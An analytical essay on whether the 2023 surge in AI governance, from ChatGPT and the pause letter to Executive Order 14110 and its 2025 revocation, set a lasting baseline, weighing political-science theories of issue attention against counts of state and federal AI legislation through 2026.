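# Was the 2023 surge of AI governance an anomaly or a lasting baseline?

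## What happened in 2023, and what is in dispute?

AI governance is the laws, standards, institutions and agreements through which governments and companies try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. For years it was mostly specialist work, but within a few months in 2023 heads of government took it up. Much of the new interest concerned frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or loss of human control. In January 2025 a new US administration revoked the main American measure from 2023. People who work on AI policy have since argued about whether the 2023 surge or the 2025 reversal was the exception.

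### From ChatGPT to the EU AI Act

In November 2022 OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released the chatbot ChatGPT as a free "research preview" (OpenAI, 2022). According to TIME, it had more than a million users within five days.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one.

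Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May and proposed an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke their licences. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (O'Brien, 2023) reported "no immediate sign" that Congress would write sweeping rules, but the law firm Pillsbury listed the Republican Lindsey Graham and three Democrats among the senators supporting the idea of a federal AI agency.

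Two weeks later, a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its signatories included Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the two most cited computer scientists in the world.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. On 1 and 2 November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a declaration. The UK Government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It committed the participants to further talks and research but imposed no binding duties.

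On 8 December negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states reached a provisional deal on the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" would have to evaluate the models, test their resistance to attack and report serious incidents. Breaches of the act could bring fines of up to 7% of global turnover. The EU had announced its plan for such a law in April 2021, well before ChatGPT was released.

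### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

The order was the broadest of these measures in the United States. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists eight principles, only one of which is about safety and security. The others cover competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership. Because the 2023 agenda covered several subjects, anyone who asks whether it survived has to specify which part they mean.

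The part that mattered most for frontier AI was a duty to report. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order gave as examples helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A company that was building such a model, or intended to, had to tell the federal government about

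- its training activities and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers,
- who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and how they secured them,
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second also had to report them. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

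This duty of disclosure was weaker than Altman's proposal in May, which would have required companies to get permission before training or releasing a model. Experts told TIME soon after the signing that the President had reached the limits of his powers and that stronger rules would need an act of Congress. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was already holding forums to prepare one. TIME noted that Congress would have to move fast, before the 2024 presidential election dominated Washington's attention, but Congress passed no comprehensive AI law in time.

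A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders, and Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it 59th among the 78 orders and memoranda of the previous administration that it revoked, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening section cites diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation as reasons for the revocations, but does not mention AI. This is some evidence that Trump revoked the order more because it was Biden's than because it dealt with AI. The evidence is limited, because he issued a second order specifically about AI within days. That order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, directed three senior officials to review every policy, regulation and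 other action that agencies had taken under the revoked order.

The international AI summits had moved away from safety by early 2025. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone contrasts the "AI Safety Summit" of November 2023 with its early 2025 successor in Paris, the "AI Action Summit", where Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."

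### Three readings

The *anomaly reading* holds that attention to AI governance rose temporarily in 2023–24 and would fall back to about its earlier level. On this view, a startling product and a run of warnings from famous people made the year unusual, and advocates mistook it for the new normal. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* comes close to this view in calling the policy window "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". A policy window is a short period in which a proposal can pass because a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable political conditions coincide.

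On the *baseline reading*, 2023 raised attention to AI governance to a lasting higher level, which the 2024 US election temporarily hid. On this view, the apparent collapse is mostly the result of one hostile administration. Anton Leicht observes in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* that AI policy became a major subject only between 2020 and 2024, so organisations in the field had never experienced a change of power and were not used to the "cyclical nature of US politics". His observation is consistent with the baseline reading but does not commit him to all of it.

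On the *volatile-baseline reading*, attention to AI governance stays above its level before ChatGPT, but its focus and political direction keep changing. Whittlestone comes closest to this reading when she writes that policymakers' interest in AI safety has "waxed and waned dramatically". She lists several possible causes, including changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of international competition. Of these, only a change of government is something the next election might undo.

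These labels are a way of sorting the debate, and few participants use them. Turned into predictions, the readings come apart as follows.

| | Anomaly | Baseline | Volatile baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of activity (bills, hearings, official action) | Falls back to roughly the level before ChatGPT | Holds near the level of 2023–24 or above it, apart from a dip where a hostile government is in power | Stays above the level before ChatGPT, with large swings |
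| Subject | Frontier AI drops off the agenda and no other AI issue fills the gap | Much the same as in 2023, with catastrophic risk still on the list | Changes with events; catastrophic risk may lose its place to other harms |
| Partisanship | Interest fades in both parties | The parties split around the 2024 election and the split later narrows | The split moves; a party may favour rules in one year and fight them in another |
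| After a change of government | A friendlier government does not bring 2023 back | A friendlier government resumes the agenda | Activity picks up, on an agenda that may look little like that of 2023 |

The January 2025 revocation does not help us decide between them, since all three allow for it. Better evidence comes from places that the presidential election did not directly change, such as state legislatures, foreign governments and public opinion. It also comes from what happens once power in Washington starts to shift again, which could first happen in the 2026 midterms. Britain is a small example of how a change of government does not always undo earlier policy. Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024, and Tech Policy Press judged that the new government was mostly keeping its predecessor's commitments on AI safety.

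Two problems complicate the comparison in the table. The first is deciding what counts as the "earlier level". Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) describes a steady growth over the past decade in demands for large technology companies to be accountable, and the EU proposed its AI law in 2021. If attention was already rising, some of the attention observed in 2025 or 2026 would have existed without the surge. It would then be fairer to compare those years with a continuation of the earlier trend than with the 2022 level, which makes it harder to show that the surge set a lasting baseline.

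The other problem with the volatile-baseline reading is that almost any outcome can count as volatility after the fact, so the reading deserves credit only for the outcomes it rules out. A return to 2022 activity levels would refute it, as would several years in which the subjects and party lines did not change.

Different readings may also be right about different things. For example, attention to AI in general could have risen permanently while attention to catastrophic risk rose only briefly. This may explain much of the apparent disagreement about 2023.

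### Attention, support, laws and risk

The debate often runs together four things, and evidence about one of them gets used as evidence about another.

*Attention* is how much time and activity legislatures, officials, media and voters devote to an issue, whatever they conclude. A Senate hearing counts equally whether the senators all oppose regulation or all call for it.

*Support for regulation* is whether people want rules. High attention or worry can make it look stronger than it is. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, but a respondent can believe that and still oppose any given law, or favour the law without letting it affect their vote. How much an issue affects a voter's choices is its salience, which is distinct from support. Support can also shift while attention stays high. The AI Now Institute's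 *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* says that companies spent 2023 insisting they were "pro-regulation" and argues that their later conduct proves those promises were worth little.

*Laws passed* refers to binding rules in force. Altman, the chief executive of the leading AI company, proposed a licensing agency, and senators from both parties supported it, but Congress did not create it.

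*Risk reduced* is how much all this lowers the chance or size of a disaster, compared with what would have happened otherwise. A law may not reduce risk at all. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, for instance, could lower risk only if somebody in government read the reports and could act on them. A company that voluntarily improves its testing, on the other hand, may reduce risk without any law. The British government tried a voluntary approach at Bletchley, where it obtained descriptions of safety policies from the leading developers. According to TIME, researchers then found that many of these policies fell short of the best practices the government had published beforehand, and that no company let safety testers check its models' training data.

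The pause letter shows how attention can last without the rest following. By the Future of Life Institute's count it has 31,810 signatures. In 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, along with strong public support, and that one has 134,015. Signatures are a poor measure of attention, since signing takes a minute and the two texts ask for different things. Still, a fourfold rise is hard to square with a public that has lost interest. Meanwhile the laboratories did not pause, no government imposed the moratorium, and developers went on to train models well beyond GPT-4. Anyone who scored the campaign by attention would call it a growing success, and anyone who scored it by what the first letter asked for would have nothing to record. (Whether the letter reduced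 risk in some less direct way, for example by making the Bletchley summit likelier, is a harder question, and the signature counts cannot answer it.)

A finding that attention lasted would favour the baseline or volatile-baseline reading over the anomaly reading, but it would not show whether the work of 2023 made anyone safer.

### Why the answer matters

Funders and researchers who worry about advanced AI have to divide money and people between policy work and technical safety research. That choice depends largely on tractability, meaning how much progress additional effort is likely to produce. Policy work looked unusually tractable in 2023, when governments were suddenly asking for advice. By early 2025 it looked much less so, at least for national regulation in the United States and for agreements that include both the United States and China. Technical work had become easier to enter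 over the same period, because developers were releasing more capable models whose weights anyone could download and experiment with.

If the anomaly reading is right, the 2023 estimates were too high and some of the people who moved into policy should probably move out again. If the baseline reading is right, leaving in 2025 would mean leaving at a low point, and the expertise and contacts that take years to build would be missing when a friendlier government arrived. The volatile-baseline reading also supports staying, but with staff who can work on several AI issues and with both parties. Leicht's account of the US turn in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* supports this reading, since he attributes part of the safety movement's trouble to a mood that swung against Democrats and technology regulation when the movement was associated with both.

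Advocates also have to decide when to act. Leicht describes a "now or never" sentiment among policy organisations that expected very advanced systems within the current administration's term and so felt they could not wait for a better president. In a later essay, *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, he expected deadlock until the midterms and a new window afterwards, which is a reason to prepare. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that gradual coalition-building is unlikely to be enough and that advocates should build plans and capacity for a sudden shift in opinion, most plausibly after an AI disaster.

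A rough calculation shows how the three readings affect the choice between pushing for a law now and waiting. Suppose a push has a 5% chance of success today and would have a 20% chance during a later opening (both numbers are invented). Saving the effort for later is then better if the chance that such an opening arrives in time is above 25%. Someone who holds the baseline reading will put that chance well above 25%, unless they also expect dangerous systems before the next change of government. Under the anomaly reading, the chance depends on another shock of the same kind, whose timing nobody can control. Under the volatile-baseline reading, an opening is likely enough, but it may be for a different law, so the 20% figure should be lower.

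The choice of policy instrument depends on the same judgement. While the executive order was still in force, Tech Policy Press faulted safety advocates for failing to protect it from politicisation. Advocates who expect power to change hands have reason to prefer a modest statute to an ambitious order, because a statute is harder to undo. Those who expect no second chance to regulate have more reason to take whatever they can get while the first one lasts.

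## When does political attention last, and when does it fade?

Political scientists studied surges of attention long before AI policy existed, mostly in the United States and on issues such as pollution, poverty and nuclear power. Four of their accounts are relevant to the 2023 surge. They explain surges differently, but a full return to the old level is not the normal outcome in any of them, which counts somewhat against the view that 2023 was an anomaly.

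### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that American public interest in most domestic problems follows a cycle that has little to do with whether the problems themselves are getting worse. It has five stages:

1. *Pre-problem.* A bad condition exists and may alarm some experts, but the public pays little attention.
2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* Dramatic events make people aware of the problem, and they feel confident that society can solve it quickly.
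3. *Realising the cost.* People gradually see that a solution would be expensive and that the problem comes from arrangements many of them like. Downs's example is smog, which comes from cars that millions of people want to drive.
4. *Decline.* Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its own second stage.
5. *Post-problem.* The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals.

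Downs thought that the agencies and programmes a government creates during a surge of attention almost always outlast it, so his account seems to support the anomaly reading only if the reader stops at the fourth stage. The Office of Economic Opportunity, which the government set up for the War on Poverty, was still running programmes after poverty had faded as a central issue. Parts of an old problem can also become part of a newer one. For these reasons, he wrote, problems that have been through the cycle almost always get a "higher average level of attention" than those the public has not yet discovered.

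Downs would expect some decline from the 2023 peak anyway, so a decline does not establish that the surge was an anomaly unless attention falls all the way back to its earlier level. But Downs did not say how far above that level attention should settle, and a level barely above it would fit his account while being of little use to advocates.

Downs also did not think that every problem goes through the cycle. He listed three features of those that do: only a minority suffers from the problem, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. Catastrophic risk from AI has the first feature in an extreme form, since nobody has yet suffered the catastrophe, and it has the second because AI companies and their users benefit from rapid development. The third is doubtful because AI developers keep releasing new systems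 for journalists to show, whereas Downs observed that interest in the problems behind the riots of the 1960s dropped when television stopped showing riots.

### A test on fifty years of federal agencies

Downs relied on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) used counts instead. Peters and Hogwood coded all 2,071 changes they could find in the organisation of the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982 as the creation, replacement or abolition of a body. They then compared activity by decade in each policy area.

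Almost every area had a clear peak decade. Where the data allowed a comparison, Peters and Hogwood reported that activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, and concluded that Downs was right about the level at which attention settles.

That average hides a lot of variation. Their "1930s" cover less than seven years and their "1970s" run to mid-1982, so the table divides their published counts by the actual number of years in each period. It covers the five areas whose busiest decade was the 1940s or the 1960s.

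| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before it | Changes per year after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Transport | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Housing and transport had fewer agency reorganisations after their peaks than before. Peters and Hogwood did not list housing among the areas that rose, but they did list education, although its busiest decade in their counts was the 1970s. Defence and international affairs rose with the Second World War and the Cold War, which are not the kind of problem Downs had in mind. Welfare is therefore the only clear case that supports his claim. The claim seems to describe a tendency rather than a rule, at least when measured by agency reorganisations, which are only a rough proxy for public attention.

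The environment, Downs's own example, shows how far public attention and official activity can diverge. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* reports Harris polls showing that the share of people who named pollution among the country's two or three biggest problems fell sharply after 1970, apparently because other issues grew and the press moved on. Yet Peters and Hogwood counted 22 changes to federal environmental bodies between 1970 and mid-1982, against 11 in the 1960s. In the twelve policy areas they could compare with Gallup polls, agency activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven cases and in the following decade in four. Official activity on AI in 2025 or 2026 could therefore be partly a delayed response to the concern of 2023.

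### How institutions keep an issue alive

Peters and Hogwood attribute this persistence to the way a new agency changes the next debate. Once it exists, nobody has to argue that the subject is the government's business. Its staff have jobs and professional standing to protect, and the people it serves have benefits to lose and often a right to be consulted.

A hostile government can still abolish an agency, but replacement was more common. In commerce, replacements rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. This suggests that a new administration may keep an AI office it inherited but change its purpose. Official attention would then continue but shift to a different subject, as the volatile-baseline reading predicts.

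Institutions are also central to punctuated equilibrium, the theory that policy barely moves for long periods and then changes abruptly. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, first published in 1993, Jones and Baumgartner followed issues such as nuclear energy, smoking and car safety over many years. They attribute the quiet periods to policy monopolies, in which a small set of institutions controls access to a subject and a widely shared positive idea, such as economic growth, protects those institutions. Outsiders stay away, partly because experts tell them the questions are too technical. Disturbances shrink as they pass through the system, which Jones and Baumgartner call negative feedback.

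The monopoly breaks when a new understanding of the subject draws in people who had taken no interest in it. Committees and agencies that had ignored the subject start to claim authority over it. Small disturbances now grow instead of shrinking (positive feedback), and politicians enthusiastically create new institutions, often without serious opposition. Afterwards, policy may return to small changes around a new baseline.

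If 2023 was a change of this kind, attention should have settled at a new level, as the baseline reading holds. But Jones and Baumgartner say the new level lasts only while the institutions that support it keep their power. Since the American programme of 2023 rested mostly on an executive order and the EU's on a statute, the theory predicts that the effect will last longer in Brussels than in Washington. It also allows for a second abrupt change in the opposite direction, for example if politicians come to see AI mainly as a source of growth or a contest with China. Jones and Baumgartner include both economic growth and independence from foreigners among the ideas that nobody in politics can openly oppose.

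American states can also keep acting on an issue when the federal government does not. In later work, Baumgartner and Jones describe how states led on welfare reform, and how legal theories promoted by Mississippi's attorney general drove most of the action on tobacco. Other places copied these innovations until national policy changed. Inaction in Congress is therefore weak evidence that political attention to an issue has faded.

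Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, tested part of the theory on several decades of government activity in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. They studied institutional friction, which is the resistance to change created by rules and procedures. High friction produces long standstills with occasional large jumps, and in all three countries friction increased at later stages of policymaking. Early-stage activity, such as parliamentary questions or hearings, should therefore respond to a surge more readily than laws and budgets do. But the finding concerns the pattern of changes and does not show whether attention stays high after a surge.

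### Policy windows

Friction helps to explain why a surge of attention often produces no law. John Kingdon's theory of policy windows deals with the exceptions. SuperSummary's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a summary of his 1984 book, says that he conducted 247 interviews over four years, from 1976 to 1979. Kingdon described three "streams" that flow largely separately:

- In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem that government should deal with.
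- In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals, criticise them and revise them, often before any politician wants them.
- The politics stream includes elections, pressure from interest groups and politicians' sense of the national mood.

A window opens when someone can join the three streams. This is the work of policy entrepreneurs, who promote a favoured solution and look for a problem to attach it to. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon's description of them as people who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". In its review of the theory, Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes visible entrepreneurs, such as lobbyists and advocates, from hidden ones, such as analysts and academics.

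Most windows for policy change close before anyone can use them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), because attention can shift to another problem before policymakers have solved the first.

Kingdon's theory predicts that after a surge like that of 2023, the window for legislation will soon close, and that it will reopen only when a new problem or a political change brings the streams together again. Congress's failure to pass a comprehensive AI law fits this prediction well. But the theory explains little about how much attention an issue gets between windows, so it cannot distinguish between the three readings. It is also easy to apply after the fact, because any failed proposal can be blamed on a missing stream. A fairer test would identify in advance which AI proposals had finished drafts and committed sponsors, then check whether those did better when the next window opened.

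### Focusing events

Disasters can open windows for policy change. Thomas Birkland calls them focusing events, which are sudden, rare and harmful, and bring a problem to the attention of the public and policymakers at the same time. Interest groups then mobilise, some to widen the debate and others to contain it. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. The size of the effect depended on the event and on which groups were already active.

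Birkland's 1997 book *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to the publisher's description, Birkland found that outrage over the highly visible damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill clean-up legislation. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less concrete results, because its effects were intangible and nuclear politics was already highly polarised. With only two cases that differ in more than one way, we cannot tell whether visibility or polarisation mattered more.

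ChatGPT's release was sudden, but it was a successful product launch with no visible disaster. On Birkland's account, 2023 was therefore an unusual surge, and the event most likely to produce strong rules on catastrophic risk had not yet happened. A later accident would get more attention, but it might change little if the harm were hard to see or the parties had already taken sides.

### What set off the 2023 surge?

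If no disaster moved governments to act, the two main candidates are the visible capabilities of the new systems and the letters and lobbying that followed them. If capabilities were responsible, further progress should renew attention without much help from advocates, whereas attention that came from advocacy depends on advocates' continued effort.

People concerned about AI risk have debated on an online forum whether advocates do better to work quietly inside institutions or to say openly what they believe. One participant suggested that the shift in acceptable opinion after ChatGPT had displaced the quiet approach in Washington. Another replied that ChatGPT was a public demonstration anyone could try, so the episode shows that groups change their minds in response to some kinds of evidence, but hardly shows that a few outspoken people can move them. This participant conceded that the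 case for outspokenness would be stronger if the pause letter or the extinction statement had caused much of the change, but did not know how far that was true.

Even then, the letters could have worked in two ways. They may have made it respectable to voice a worry that people already had. Or, as the second participant pointed out, they may simply have informed policymakers that many experts were worried. Respectability can disappear when prominent supporters stop speaking out. Knowledge of expert opinion lasts longer, but a second letter adds less to it than the first, and newly elected politicians may have to learn it again.

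ChatGPT appeared almost four months before the pause letter, so the letter cannot explain any rise in attention during those months. After that, the effects of new capabilities and campaigning are hard to separate, because OpenAI released GPT-4 only eight days before the letter. Comparing countries would help, since people in many of them could use ChatGPT while English-language campaigns reached some governments much more than others. A similar rise where there was little campaigning would point to capabilities. So would later rises that followed striking new products but not new open letters. Records of what officials read and whom they met before acting would be better evidence still, because their later accounts of their reasons may be unreliable.

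Researchers should also look separately at which AI issues gained attention. A chatbot that writes essays gives people reasons to think about jobs, schools and copyright, but not obviously about human extinction. The letters raised that subject, and within months the Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophic harm. It is therefore plausible that AI's capabilities increased attention to AI in general, while advocates directed some of that attention to catastrophic risk.

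An earlier dispute over biotechnology followed a similar course. Since the early 1980s, a few interest groups had been warning that genetically modified crops were poorly monitored. Nisbet (2006) describes how a campaigner suspected in 2000 that StarLink, a genetically modified maize approved only for animal feed, had got into taco shells and other foods. StarLink gave the groups a specific case to support their warning, but it took people who were already looking for such a case to make use of it.

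AI risk also had advocates for years before 2023, and governments paid them little attention, so advocacy alone was probably not enough. It is harder to say whether new capabilities alone would have been enough, because the letters came so soon after them. If capabilities were the main cause, AI may come to resemble what Zahariadis, in *Agenda-setting and Multiple Streams*, calls a window "with a long shadow", one that stays open because the disruption behind it continues. But people get used to progress, and legislators may see little difference between an old model and a new one that scores higher on technical tests. Progress should renew political attention mainly when people outside the field can see it. Whether they then think about catastrophic risk or something else will depend partly on who is ready to explain the progress to them.

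## Did government activity on AI fall after 2023?

By most measures, government activity on AI did not fall after 2023. American state legislatures introduced and passed far more AI bills in 2025 than in 2023, and the federal government issued more than twice as many AI-related regulations. Congress heard fewer witnesses on AI than in 2023, but more than five times as many as in 2022. The 2023 surge would be an anomaly only if activity had fallen back to its level before ChatGPT, and no measure with data through 2025 had done so.

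The counts are rough, though, and organisations that seem to count the same thing often disagree. Published totals of state AI bills for 2025 range from 210 to 1,208.

### The figures from 2022 to 2026

MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, defines AI bills broadly. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 bills introduced and 99 enacted in 2024, and 1,208 introduced and 144 enacted in 2025. For 2023, its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* gives only an upper limit of 200 bills. *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States*, from CAID, a research centre at the University of Denver, counts bills whose main subject is AI.

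The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) keeps its own tracker. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) uses it for bills aimed at the private sector, and *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (Free State Foundation, 2026) uses it for all AI bills in the current session. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) makes a much narrower count for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit. New York University's Center on Technology Policy tallies enacted laws, and *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) updates that tally to 1 July.

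Most of the federal and international figures come from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers hearings and gives the 2025 totals for federal regulations and state laws. *Policy and Governance* (2025), the online summary of the previous edition, has the earlier totals and the figures for mentions of AI in legislatures. The full chapter, in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), adds figures for bills in Congress and laws worldwide.

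In the table, a dash means that the source states no comparable figure for that year.

| Series | Source | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State bills, broad definition | MultiState | – | under 200 | 634 | 1,208 | – |
| State bills, all AI | Free State Foundation | – | – | – | over 1,000 | over 800 by 20 March |
| State bills mainly about AI | CAID | 64 | 328 | – | 657 | – |
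| State bills aimed at the private sector | Botero and Zweifel-Keegan | – | 86 | – | 589 | – |
| State bills that could affect private firms | Gluck and colleagues | – | – | – | 210 | – |
| State laws | MultiState | – | – | 99 | 144 | – |
| State laws | Stanford HAI | – | 49 | 131 | 150 | – |
| State laws | Brennen | – | – | – | 159 (121 by 1 July) | 109 by 1 July |
| Witnesses at congressional AI hearings | Stanford HAI | 18 | 131 | – | 102 | – |
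| Federal AI-related regulations | Stanford HAI | – | 25 | 59 | 58 | – |
| AI bills introduced in Congress | Stanford HAI | 75–80 (implied) | 171 | 221 | – | – |
| Mentions of AI in 75 countries' legislatures | Stanford HAI | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – | – |
| AI laws passed in 116 countries and territories | Stanford HAI | over 40 (implied) | 30 | 40 | – | – |

Growth is clearest in the states. CAID's count of state bills rose fivefold in 2023, had doubled again by 2025, and probably rose further in 2026. The total since 2019 is 2,736, including 1,049 from 2022, 2023 and 2025. Because 2023 was the previous peak in CAID's data, 2024 added at most about 328. That leaves more than 1,300 bills for 2019–2021 and 2026 together, and probably few of them are from 2019–2021, because the years before ChatGPT were quiet.

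Brennen's count of enacted state AI laws, however, was slightly lower in 2026, at 109 by 1 July compared with 121 a year earlier. The number of states that had enacted at least one fell from 39 to 29. Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states that acted, though he found no simple pattern by party or by the federal broadband money at stake.

The legislative calendar could explain much of the drop. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they had little chance to pass anything in 2026. Stanford HAI counted 12 AI laws in Texas alone in 2025, equal to the difference between the two July totals, although Stanford and NYU count laws slightly differently.

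The July figures also miss California, which tends to finish late. Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom later signed 13 AI laws and more than a dozen bills on children's online safety, some of which cover chatbots. States would have to enact 50 laws after 1 July to match 2025's total of 159, and they enacted 38 in the same months of 2025. The final total looks more likely than not to be somewhat below 2025's, but nowhere near as low as 2023's. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology firms, found that nearly every state with a session in 2026 introduced AI legislation. CCIA wants a single national approach, which gives it a reason to stress state activity, but the other counts support this finding.

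Less is known about Congress. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition does not include the series on AI bills in Congress or mentions of AI in legislatures worldwide, so both end before the new administration took office. They show that the surge continued into 2024, when mentions rose by 21%, but not what happened after the reversal.

The number of AI laws passed worldwide is the only series in which 2023 was not a high point. Governments passed more AI laws in 2022 than in either 2023 or 2024. Most of the 2022 laws must have been in preparation before ChatGPT appeared that November, so governments were already working on a good deal of AI legislation when the surge began.

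### Why the trackers disagree

The 2025 bill totals differ mostly because the trackers define AI bills differently. MultiState includes bills on study task forces, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition, as well as bills that protect a "right to compute". CAID's total of 657 covers only "core" bills and excludes "adjacent" ones, in which AI is a tool within a subject such as health care or criminal justice.

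Gluck and colleagues wanted to know what companies would have to comply with, so they left out bills that mention AI in passing, change criminal law or set up task forces, as well as all bills on subjects such as elections, housing and public education. They kept bills on government use of AI if these were likely to put requirements on private suppliers. This left 210 bills in 42 states. NCSL's tracker had 589 private-sector bills in the same year, nearly three times as many, under a similar description. Evidently, even careful organisations can apply a label like "private-sector AI bill" very differently.

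MultiState's figure for 2023 also looks too low. It counted fewer than 200 AI bills that year, while CAID counted 328 that were mainly about AI, even though MultiState's definition is much wider. MultiState compiles its count from tracking it does for clients, and a likely explanation is that it searched less thoroughly for AI bills in 2023 than it did later. If so, the sixfold increase in its figures from 2023 to 2025 exaggerates the growth. CAID applies one classification to bulk records from all the states, so the doubling in its figures is the safer estimate.

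Counts of enacted laws differ less. For 2025, they range from "roughly 100" (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, 2026) to 159 (Brennen). For the first half of 2026, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, counts 84 measures in 27 states (*84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety*, 2026), while Brennen counts 109 in 29. The coalition's total is lower even though it includes bills that had passed but were not yet law.

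Similar totals can still come from different lists of laws. Stanford HAI counts a state law if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". This excludes a law on "synthetic media" that never uses the phrase, but includes a long law with a single clause on AI. Keyword counts can also rise even if legislators are no more interested in AI than before. As AI becomes a household term, they will put it into insurance or school bills that would once have referred to software or algorithms. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the growth since 2022 comes from this change in wording.

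What a law count means for AI companies depends on whom the laws bind. MultiState sorted its 144 laws from 2025 as follows:

- 27 imposed no mandates at all. One Mississippi law, for example, concerned a task force to study AI.
- 22 bound only public bodies.
- 67 dealt with particular misuses, above all deepfakes.
- 28 put specific duties on private developers or deployers of AI, and most of these were narrow.

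The 144 figure is the better measure of how busy legislators were with AI, while the 28 better reflects how much they regulated the industry. Only two of the 28, one in California and one in New York, were safety laws for developers of frontier AI.

Another problem with the AI Index is that its methods change between editions. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) counted 181 AI bills in Congress in 2023, but the 2025 edition lists 171 for the same year. The number of countries whose legislatures the index tracked for mentions of AI also rose from 49 in the 2024 edition to 75 in the 2025 edition.

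The biggest change in method affects the count of national laws. The 2025 edition searched for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the legislation of 116 countries and territories. The 2026 edition covers only the G20 and takes its data from another organisation, Digital Policy Alert. As a result, the older edition lists 27 AI laws passed by the United States by the end of 2024, while the newer one lists only 25 by the end of 2025. Russia had 20 laws in the older edition, level with Portugal in second place, but the newer one puts it among countries that had passed "very few, if any". The 2026 edition's chart shows 11 laws in the G20 in 2025. The apparent fall from 40 in 2024 comes from the change in method, not from a collapse in lawmaking.

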